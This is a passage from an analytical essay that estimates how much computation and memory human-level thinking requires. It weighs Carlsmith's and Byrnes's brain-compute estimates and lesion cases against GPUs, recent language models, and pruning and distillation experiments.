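Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second per neuron. Carlsmith thinks that is far too high, because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites Peter Lennie's 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. One operation per spike is enough if the spike only adds the synapse's strength to the voltage. The high figure of 100 operations per spike allows for the way the spike's effect rises and fades, and for other complications. Carlsmith estimates the operations needed for learning in much the same way.

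He separately estimates the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each again gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%.

The range could be badly wrong in either direction. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the network they arrived at uses about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. At that rate, the whole brain would need 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this interesting but doesn't rely on it, partly because a smaller network might do the same job. He also tries his own method on a computer chip, as if nobody knew how the chip worked.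 Counting one operation each time a transistor could switch gives an estimate of 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, 200,000 times the 10<sup>14</sup> the chip performs.

### Scaling up from one region

The main rival method starts from a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion before it sends signals to the brain. In his experience with robot vision, one detection took about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Moravec assumed that each carried ten detections a second, which comes to 10<sup>9</sup> calculations per second for the retina. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second for the brain.

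The size of the region relative to the brain affects only that last step, but the effect is large. Moravec scaled by mass and volume. Scaling by neurons would have given him 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup>, and scaling by synapses 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. Moravec also took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, while a later author used 0.4, a difference that changes an estimate scaled by mass twentyfold. Leaving out the cerebellum would cut an estimate scaled by neurons to a fifth but hardly change one scaled by mass.

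Moravec's starting figure may also be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Two recent artificial networks that predict the retina's signals would take about 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. Extrapolating from the retina to the brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight because they depend on rough guesses about how the networks would scale to a whole retina.

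Carlsmith also applies the method to the visual cortex, using a program that sorts photographs into categories. The program uses 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to process ten images a second. He then has to guess how much of the visual cortex does this job, and how much more computing the program would need to do it as well as a person. In his middle case, the job takes 1% of the visual cortex and the program needs 100 times the computing, which implies 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. He admits that it may not make sense to assign the job a fraction of the visual cortex.

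In surgical patients, a single hemisphere can take on both face and word recognition, which makes that share even harder to define. The amount of cortex a task occupies in an ordinary brain is evidently not a fixed requirement.

### Carlsmith on tissue a task doesn't need

Carlsmith says that a computer would not have to match the whole brain to do some tasks. His examples include people without a cerebellum and the Hopkins hemispherectomy patients. The cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons, but he doubts that leaving it out would reduce his estimate by that much. It uses less than 10% of the brain's energy and may have a similarly small share of the synapses, which dominate most versions of his calculation.

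He also wants a figure that covers everything a brain can do, and suspects that neurosurgery and calligraphy depend on the cerebellum. He doubts, on evolutionary grounds, that any large part of the brain is unnecessary. In any case, he thinks leaving out tissue is unlikely to lower the estimate by a factor of ten.

The point about neurosurgery and calligraphy applies only if the machine is meant to have the full range of human abilities. If the question is about reasoning and language, manual skill is irrelevant and the cerebellum is a reasonable candidate for removal. Carlsmith's point about synapses applies in both cases.

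### The subtraction

The table below shows how many times smaller the total becomes when each structure is left out. "Half the cortex" includes the white matter beneath it.

| Measure | Without the cerebellum | Without half the cortex | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 5.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| Mass | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Energy | at most 1.1 | about 1.7 | about 2 |
| Synapses | about 1.04 | about 1.9 | about 2.1 |

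The neuron and mass figures come from the four-brain count by Azevedo and colleagues. The energy row uses Carlsmith's upper limit of 10% for the cerebellum's share and assumes that the cortex and its white matter use energy in proportion to their mass. Carlsmith gives no synapse count for the cerebellum, so the last row assumes 4 trillion synapses there and 100 trillion in the cortex, and ignores the rest of the brain.

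The computing needed could therefore fall by a factor of almost ten or only about two. The synapse row fits Carlsmith's main method best, because that method counts computation for each spike arriving at a synapse. His calculation for firing decisions counts computation per neuron, and there the cerebellum would account for 80% of the total. But that calculation assumes that imitating a granule cell takes as much computation as imitating a cortical neuron, which has far more inputs. A factor of about two is therefore more realistic.

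Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. Dividing by ten would shift it by one order of magnitude, and dividing by two would shift it by less than a third of one. Halving lowers the ends of the range to 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which are still four orders of magnitude apart. An error in the average firing rate could easily change the estimate more than the loss of a hemisphere would.

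The last column also combines losses that have never been studied in one person. Hemispherectomy patients keep the cerebellum, and people born without a cerebellum have both hemispheres. Each group may depend on the structure that the other lacks. If people without a cerebellum function because the cortex takes over some of its work, a person who also had only half a cortex might be unable to compensate. We therefore can't add the reductions from the two groups and assume that a person could think with what remains.

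The best single case is the Chicago girl, with 55% of the usual hemisphere volume and a normal cerebellum. If her synapses were reduced in proportion, Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would fall to about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

Steven Byrnes reaches a lower estimate than Carlsmith, for reasons that have little to do with missing tissue. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run an artificial general intelligence at human speed. To qualify, the system would have to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes allows a few years for researchers to make the software efficient after they first learn how to build such a system. The computer's graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s.

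Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation but chooses lower inputs. He prefers 10<sup>14</sup> synapses to 10<sup>15</sup>, partly because the higher number comes from assuming that every neuron in the brain has as many synapses as a large cortical cell. Using the lower number already removes most of the cerebellum's contribution to the estimate, so also dividing by five to exclude its neurons would count the same reduction twice. With about 0.1 spikes per second and one operation per spike, Byrnes gets 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. He calls 10<sup>14</sup> "a very conservative upper bound".

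Byrnes thinks the true requirement is lower, mainly because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes far longer. Byrnes guesses that this difference reduces the requirement by a factor of 100, and says he is offering no justification for the number. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. A program that imitated the Super Nintendo console perfectly strained a 3-gigahertz computer, but programs that were good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

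By comparison, the factor of two he allows for irrelevant processing is minor. He expects a larger but uncertain saving because the brain was never optimised for science. If he is wrong about how far software can simplify the brain's methods, the error could easily be 50 times as large as the saving from leaving out irrelevant processing.

### How much the machine must remember

A computer needs enough memory to store the system's knowledge, however fast its processor is. Carlsmith's figures assume enough memory and fast enough access to it, so they alone cannot show which real computers would be adequate.

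Byrnes argues that the brain stores surprisingly little. He estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a large language model also contains, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it contains 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person does. These figures imply about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes for all of it. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes. Ten gigabytes is only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse in the brain.

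In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader pointed out the case of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says the change isn't a problem because he had left plenty of room. But the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so storing 100 gigabytes would take five cards. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second but 100 gigabytes only ten times. Byrnes thinks most memories are dormant at any moment, in which case the system would rarely need to read everything.

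Several readers disagreed with the memory argument or with the arithmetic. One called the argument circular because it relies on the assumption that a 2022 language model already contains everything human-level language requires.

Another reader pointed out that GPUs reach their advertised speed only on dense grids of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. Most of the multiplications would be by zero, and the real requirement would be nearer 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Reading 10<sup>14</sup> synapse strengths quickly enough would take about 100 of the gaming cards. The reader thought Byrnes's low figure for stored knowledge didn't help, because a highly compressed store takes more computation to use. They also thought the cerebellum would take even more computing power to simulate than the cortex, because its connections are sparser. Leaving it out might therefore save more computing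 power on this kind of hardware than the table suggests.

A computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models started from 68 billion neurons (perhaps a slip for 86 billion) with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second. That comes to 6.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, which 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs could perform. But storing the connections would take 68 terabytes of memory, which would require hundreds of GPUs, and the engineer estimated that the GPUs alone would cost $24 million. The calculation uses the same number of connections for every neuron, so it would exaggerate the saving from leaving out the cerebellum.

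Byrnes replied that a future programmer need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. Cortical neurons seem to work in groups of about 100, and a program could replace each group with one simpler unit that does the same job. He also compared GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex that does similar work. He estimated that this tissue uses about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations in the third of a second it might take to have a thought, and that GPT-3 uses about a tenth of that to process a word, a step he considers roughly comparable. The reader who had raised the sparsity problem thought the two were about equal, given the uncertainty. Either result makes it hard to argue that the brain stores its knowledge so wastefully to save computation, but both depend on the loose comparison between processing a word and having a thought.

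Forecasters have also given higher estimates than Byrnes. When he wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considered this at least 3,000 times too high.

### Is the brain near the physical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of Byrnes's post, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine running on 10 watts can be. He calculates the minimum energy needed to send signals reliably along wires and to multiply numbers at the precision of a synapse, and finds that the brain uses at most about ten times that much. He also says Carlsmith's range is needlessly wide because it gives weight to poorly informed estimates.

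Physicists can calculate the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At the brain's temperature and power, that minimum allows roughly 10<sup>22</sup> erasures a second, which Carlsmith uses to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. The physicist David Wolpert expects such calculations to greatly overstate the real amount. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to pass one bit along its output fibre. Byrnes similarly objects that moving a bit from one place to another involves no erasure.

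*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects Cannell's claim that the brain is near the limit, as do his other opponents. They disagree partly about which limit he means. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* restates his view as a claim about "practical 10W computers", which is more modest than a claim about the laws of physics.

Even if Cannell is right, a thinking machine may not need as many operations as a whole brain. A brain could use very little energy per operation and still perform many operations that a given task does not require. Electricity is also cheap. Byrnes calculates that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour in electricity.

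Cannell's point about memory matters more for hardware. He says a single GPU of 2021 was fast enough to run a network the size of the brain at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. He concludes that running the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run about 1,000 copies at once. On this view, half the synapses would need about half the GPUs. Going by the firmest evidence from missing tissue, the smallest possible installation would therefore need somewhat under 600 GPUs instead of 1,000.

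### A crow built for science

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that far larger savings are possible. In a 2018 interview quoted in Byrnes's post, he said that AIs no more sophisticated than crows could do a significant part of people's intellectual work. People once thought chess demanded human intelligence, he said, but a computer can play it at a superhuman level with less computation than an insect's brain performs. He said that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. He thought it conceivable that a system as smart as a crow but designed for science would outcompete people at it.

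A raven has about a fortieth of a human's neurons and about a hundredth of the brain mass. Scaling Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by these ratios gives roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. No neurological case supports a reduction this large, since nobody has been shown to reason well with a fortieth of the usual neurons. Christiano instead argues that ravens evolved to fly, feed and deal with other ravens, whereas a machine with the same resources could be designed for other tasks.

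Carlsmith also consulted Christiano, who expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. The two views are compatible if science is not one of those tasks. In that case, a small machine might do excellent research but fail to match a person at some other tasks.

### Beside the AI models of 2025 and 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, a $10,000 GPU performed about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> in the number format most common in AI. A single chip can therefore reach the computing speed that Carlsmith considers probably sufficient.

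The AI models themselves use much less than that for a single conversation. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, learned numbers roughly analogous to synapse strengths. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At 50 tokens a second, this takes about 3.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, or 3.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s at the same speed. Neither figure includes the computation that relates each token to earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation.

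These rates are below Carlsmith's range and about 1/300 of 10<sup>15</sup>. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than 96% of human participants in online programming contests. So at least one kind of demanding reasoning needs far less computing speed than most estimates give for the brain.

The comparison can't show that 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s is enough for everything a person does. R1 handles only text, and its parameters stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't learn from experience as an employee would. A hundred copies working together on one project would use 100 times as much computing as one copy. The companies with the strongest models of 2026 generally don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them.

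These models do support Cannell on memory. At one byte per parameter, R1 needs 671 gigabytes of memory, or nine H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The nine chips could perform more than 2,000 times the arithmetic that one conversation needs, so companies serve many users at once to avoid wasting that capacity.

R1 is also far smaller than any human brain known to support ordinary reasoning. At normal density, the Chicago girl's one hemisphere would have about 55 trillion synapses, roughly 80 times R1's parameter count. A synapse and a parameter are not equivalent, but the gap is large enough that patients provide very little evidence about systems of R1's size. AI models are better evidence than people with missing brain tissue for the claim that human-level thinking needs far less than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

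## Whether spare tissue is needed for learning

An adult who can still do their job after losing brain tissue learned it before the loss, and might never have learned it without that tissue. A hardware estimate that leaves out the lost tissue could therefore be about right for a machine that only uses skills it already has, but too low for one that has to learn them.

Comparing brains with artificial neural networks, Gwern Branwen argues in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* that learning may require a large network even if a small one could hold what was learned. Engineers can shrink almost any trained network and lose only a little performance, yet larger networks learn better than smaller ones. Branwen attributes this to the fact that training proceeds by small adjustments. A huge network nearly always has some parameter whose adjustment would help a little, while a small one is more likely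 to get stuck at a mediocre solution that no small change improves.

Engineers can then keep the small version, but nobody can shrink an educated adult brain and copy it into a baby, so every child has to start with a large one. If Branwen is right, the fact that some adults can lose brain tissue doesn't show that the tissue was wasted. Natural selection could have preserved it because children need it to learn.

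Steven Byrnes reached a similar view in a June 2024 correction to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He suggests that most of the cortex's capacity holds a vast number of unlikely guesses about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up. After training, an engineer could discard these guesses and keep the small part that the system acts on. He offers no experiment to support this idea.

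### Pruning and distillation

Pruning means deleting connections or whole layers (successive stages of processing) from a trained network. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with the design of Meta's Llama 3.1. They then removed 16 of its 32 layers, which left 4.5 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained models of that smaller size from scratch. Each model's score is its average over eight tests of common sense, science and reasoning, on which guessing would score about 34%.

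| Model | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 200 billion tokens | 68.6% |
| Half the layers removed | None after the cut | 41.5% |
| Half the layers removed | 50 billion tokens after the cut | 64.4% |
| Small from the start | 50 billion tokens | 60.7% |
| Small from the start | 250 billion tokens | 66.2% |
| Small from the start | 500 billion tokens | 67.3% |

The cut destroyed most of the network's abilities, and additional training equal to a quarter of the original amount restored most of them. The team had looked for the block of layers whose removal did the least harm, so an arbitrary cut would probably have done more.

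Deleting scattered connections did much less damage. When the team removed the half of the individual connections that seemed to matter least, the score fell only to about 65% before any further training. Strokes and operations remove tissue in lumps, which this evidence suggests is more damaging than scattered loss.

In distillation, engineers train a small network to copy a large one. An ordinary language model learns from the word that came next in a text. The small network also learns from the probabilities the large one gave to all the other possible words, so it gets more information from the same text. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined pruning and distillation to shrink an Alibaba model from 80 billion parameters to 23 billion. Its average score on eight tests fell from 82.7 to 73.5. Pruning followed by ordinary training gave 70.0. A network of the same small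 design that started from random values scored 61.7 with the same training budget, even though it was trained to copy the large model.

This is weaker support for Branwen than it looks, because the pruned network started with what the large model had learned in its original training, while the random one started untrained. Xu and colleagues corrected for this by training a small model on all 250 billion tokens that the pruned one had received before and after pruning. The small model scored 66.2% and the pruned one 64.4%. Against models pruned by three other methods, which removed layers or channels (groups of connections within a layer), the small model scored higher once and lower twice, each time by less than two points. Models pruned by removing individual connections still did slightly better than small ones in most of the comparisons.

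### What became of the lottery ticket hypothesis

Branwen wrote that training the small network directly "simply doesn't work". The claim draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) describes it as the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that could have learned the task alone in about the same time. To find one, researchers train the whole network, delete the weakest connections, reset the rest to their starting values and train again. On this view, a large network does well because it contains more tickets.

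Later work found that, in larger networks, the method succeeds only if researchers reset the connections to their values from shortly after training began, so some early learning by the whole network seems to matter. A winning ticket's pattern of connections also does badly in a new network with different random starting values. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that the pattern does much better if researchers first rearrange it to suit the new network. The poor results were therefore at least partly due to a mismatch between the pattern and the new network, rather than an inability of sparse networks to learn.

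Other researchers found that sparse networks with fixed connections tend to get stuck during training, and that letting the connections change helps them escape. Brains are more like the networks with changing connections, since they form and remove synapses as they learn. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that language models contain many subnetworks that can be trained further by trial and error, and that randomly choosing enough parameters reliably produces one. But these models had already learned from a lot of text, so the result doesn't show that a random subset could learn from scratch.

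Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence against Branwen's wording in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that distillation can't beat ordinary training if the small model gets enough data or computation. They advise anyone who wants only one small model, and has no large one to copy, to train the small one directly.

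Branwen's argument still holds in a weaker form, which is that a large network learns more than a small one from the same experience. Xu and colleagues' full-size model scored 68.6% after 200 billion tokens, and the small one still scored lower after 500 billion. Limited capacity alone doesn't explain the gap. The team pruned Meta's own version of the model, which had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, to the same small size, and it reached 69.2% after further training.

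Children can't get two and a half times as much experience to learn from. A reader of *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, another of Byrnes's essays, guesses that people read, hear and think about a billion words in a lifetime, a tiny fraction of what these language models receive. Extra capacity could help a great deal when someone has so little to learn from. One of the people Byrnes consulted suggested this too, and added that spare capacity may also make up for neurons that fire unreliably or die.

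### When the loss happens

An adult who has just had a large stroke resembles a fully trained network just after part of it has been removed. A child who has a hemispherectomy is more like a network that loses half its layers early and then gets most of its training. The lottery ticket experiments are fairly close to the child's case, because researchers return the network to an early stage and continue training only part of it. But they choose which connections to keep after seeing the fully trained network, and a surgeon can't see how the child's brain would have developed.

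A pruned network's early advantage over one trained from scratch fades with further training. The pruned model led by 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens, counted from the pruning for one model and from random initialization for the other. Its lead fell to 3.7 points at 50 billion tokens and 0.8 at 500 billion. If brains behave similarly, a child who loses a hemisphere at age three should end up much like one born without it, provided the other hemisphere is healthy. Most surgical patients do far worse than the Chicago girl who was born without a left hemisphere, but their disease explains the difference better than the timing of the loss does.

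The girl's case and that of EG, who grew up without a left temporal lobe, are also the best evidence against applying Branwen's argument to the whole brain. Both learned to talk without the missing tissue, so even learning ordinary language doesn't require a complete brain.

Branwen could reasonably reply that half a brain is still a very large network. The girl's one hemisphere probably has at least 50 times as many synapses as there are bits in Byrnes's estimate of what an adult knows. The cases put an upper limit of roughly half the usual cortex on the spare capacity that learning requires. The girl was slow to understand words at first but caught up later, as a smaller network would with more training, though children fall behind for many other reasons.

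### Where the comparison with networks fails

People learn throughout life, but most artificial neural networks stop learning once they are trained. Branwen describes shrunken networks as inflexible and thinks a brain needs its spare capacity to cope with new problems. A person who lost that capacity at 20 might still pass every test of what they already knew but struggle to learn a new trade.

Brains and networks also learn by different rules. A network's training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, averages this over many examples and then adjusts all the parameters at once. Xu and colleagues used about 4 million tokens for each adjustment. A person can learn from a single event, and neuroscientists don't yet know what rule the brain uses. If the brain isn't prone to getting stuck the way small networks are, Branwen's explanation of why people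 need large brains is much weaker.

Brains also differ from pruned networks in how ageing affects learning. Researchers can choose how quickly a pruned network changes when they retrain it. Too high a rate erases what the network had learned, but a good setting restores most of its ability. Nobody can make an adult's cortex learn like a child's again, so networks don't help explain why E.C., who lost his left hemisphere at 47, recovered so much less language than children do.

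### Other reasons damage may do little harm

The brain may store the same thing many times. Byrnes gives the example of detecting edges in an image. A typical image-recognition program learns to do this once and applies the same parameters everywhere in the picture. The visual cortex consists of perhaps hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a bit of the view, and he thinks each must learn about edges for itself. Damage to some patches leaves a blind spot but doesn't remove the knowledge of what an edge is. A computer could keep one copy, so it wouldn't need an equivalent of the extra tissue either to learn about edges or to detect them.

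Different structures may also be able to do the same job, which the biologist Gerald Edelman called degeneracy. The psychologist Tom Stafford gives the example of meeting someone for the second time. You might remember the person's reputation for being nice, recall an occasion when they were nice, or just have a good feeling about them. Each depends on different brain areas, and any of them would lead you to trust the person.

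Stafford uses degeneracy to help explain the case of a Chinese woman born without a cerebellum, but she is a poor example because she had 24 years to adapt. He agreed with a reader who objected that being born without a structure differs from losing it as an adult. Degeneracy is easier to recognise after a sudden injury, since the alternative structure is already working and the patient shouldn't need months to recover. If either of two structures can do the job, losing both should also do far more harm than losing one.

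Tests can also be too easy to reveal a loss. The French company Mistral pruned and distilled a model with 24 billion parameters down to 3 billion. *Ministral 3* (2026) gives scores for both models.

| Test | 24 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 52.1 | 49.3 |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 81.0 | 70.7 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 79.3 | 59.2 |
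| Mathematics with pictures (MathVista) | 51.3 | 23.3 |
| Written mathematics (MATH) | 55.8 | 60.1 |

The small model lost a lot of factual knowledge and more than half of its score on problems with pictures. It did better at written mathematics, probably because its later training included better material for that. Someone who gave only the reading test would miss the losses and might conclude that seven-eighths of the network was unnecessary.

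Branwen expects the same of people with hydrocephalus, whose small deficits on simple tasks may add up to large ones on complicated tasks. Some knowledge is also useful only once in a lifetime, so a person who never learned it seems like everyone else until they need it, and no ordinary test would reveal the gap. This argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because Branwen can always suggest a harder test. It is more convincing where researchers have found such a deficit, as they did when patients with frontal lobe damage and good test scores failed at running errands.

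### Running a system and training it

A system that takes less computation to run can take more to train. Xu and colleagues' small model uses only 53% as much arithmetic per token as the full-size model. But training it on 500 billion tokens took about a third more arithmetic than training the full-size model on 200 billion, and the small model still scored slightly lower.

Evidence from adults who lost brain tissue is mainly about how much tissue people need to use abilities they have already learned. People who grew up without the tissue provide better evidence about how much is needed for learning, but they may have needed more time or teaching to reach the same level.

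A company can train a large model once, shrink it and run millions of copies, so the training cost per copy is tiny. A machine that kept learning while in use, as people do, might need to keep its spare capacity. In that case, shrinking it would save less than the results for finished networks suggest.

Byrnes points out that brains and language models differ enormously in how much computation learning takes compared with working afterwards. Raising a baby to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work, because the same brain runs for 20 years instead of one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the equivalent ratio for AI at perhaps "several hundred million". Byrnes has no good explanation for this difference of about seven orders of magnitude, except that brains and language models use different algorithms.

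Others have suggested to Byrnes that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before then. In that case, the brain has far more capacity than a lifetime of learning can fill, which would fit the idea that extra capacity makes up for short experience. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is the main reason. He doesn't believe the brain can store nearly that much, and people's skills often level off well before the end of their lives.

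If AI could learn as brains do, training would be far cheaper than Karnofsky's ratio implies. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 30 years would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Ajeya Cotra used this figure in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy and estimated that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. She gave the approach a weight of only 5% and assumed that a computer would probably need about 1,000 times as many operations as the brain. Byrnes expects it to need fewer. The reduction in computation from learning with half the cortex would be small compared with the difference between their expectations.
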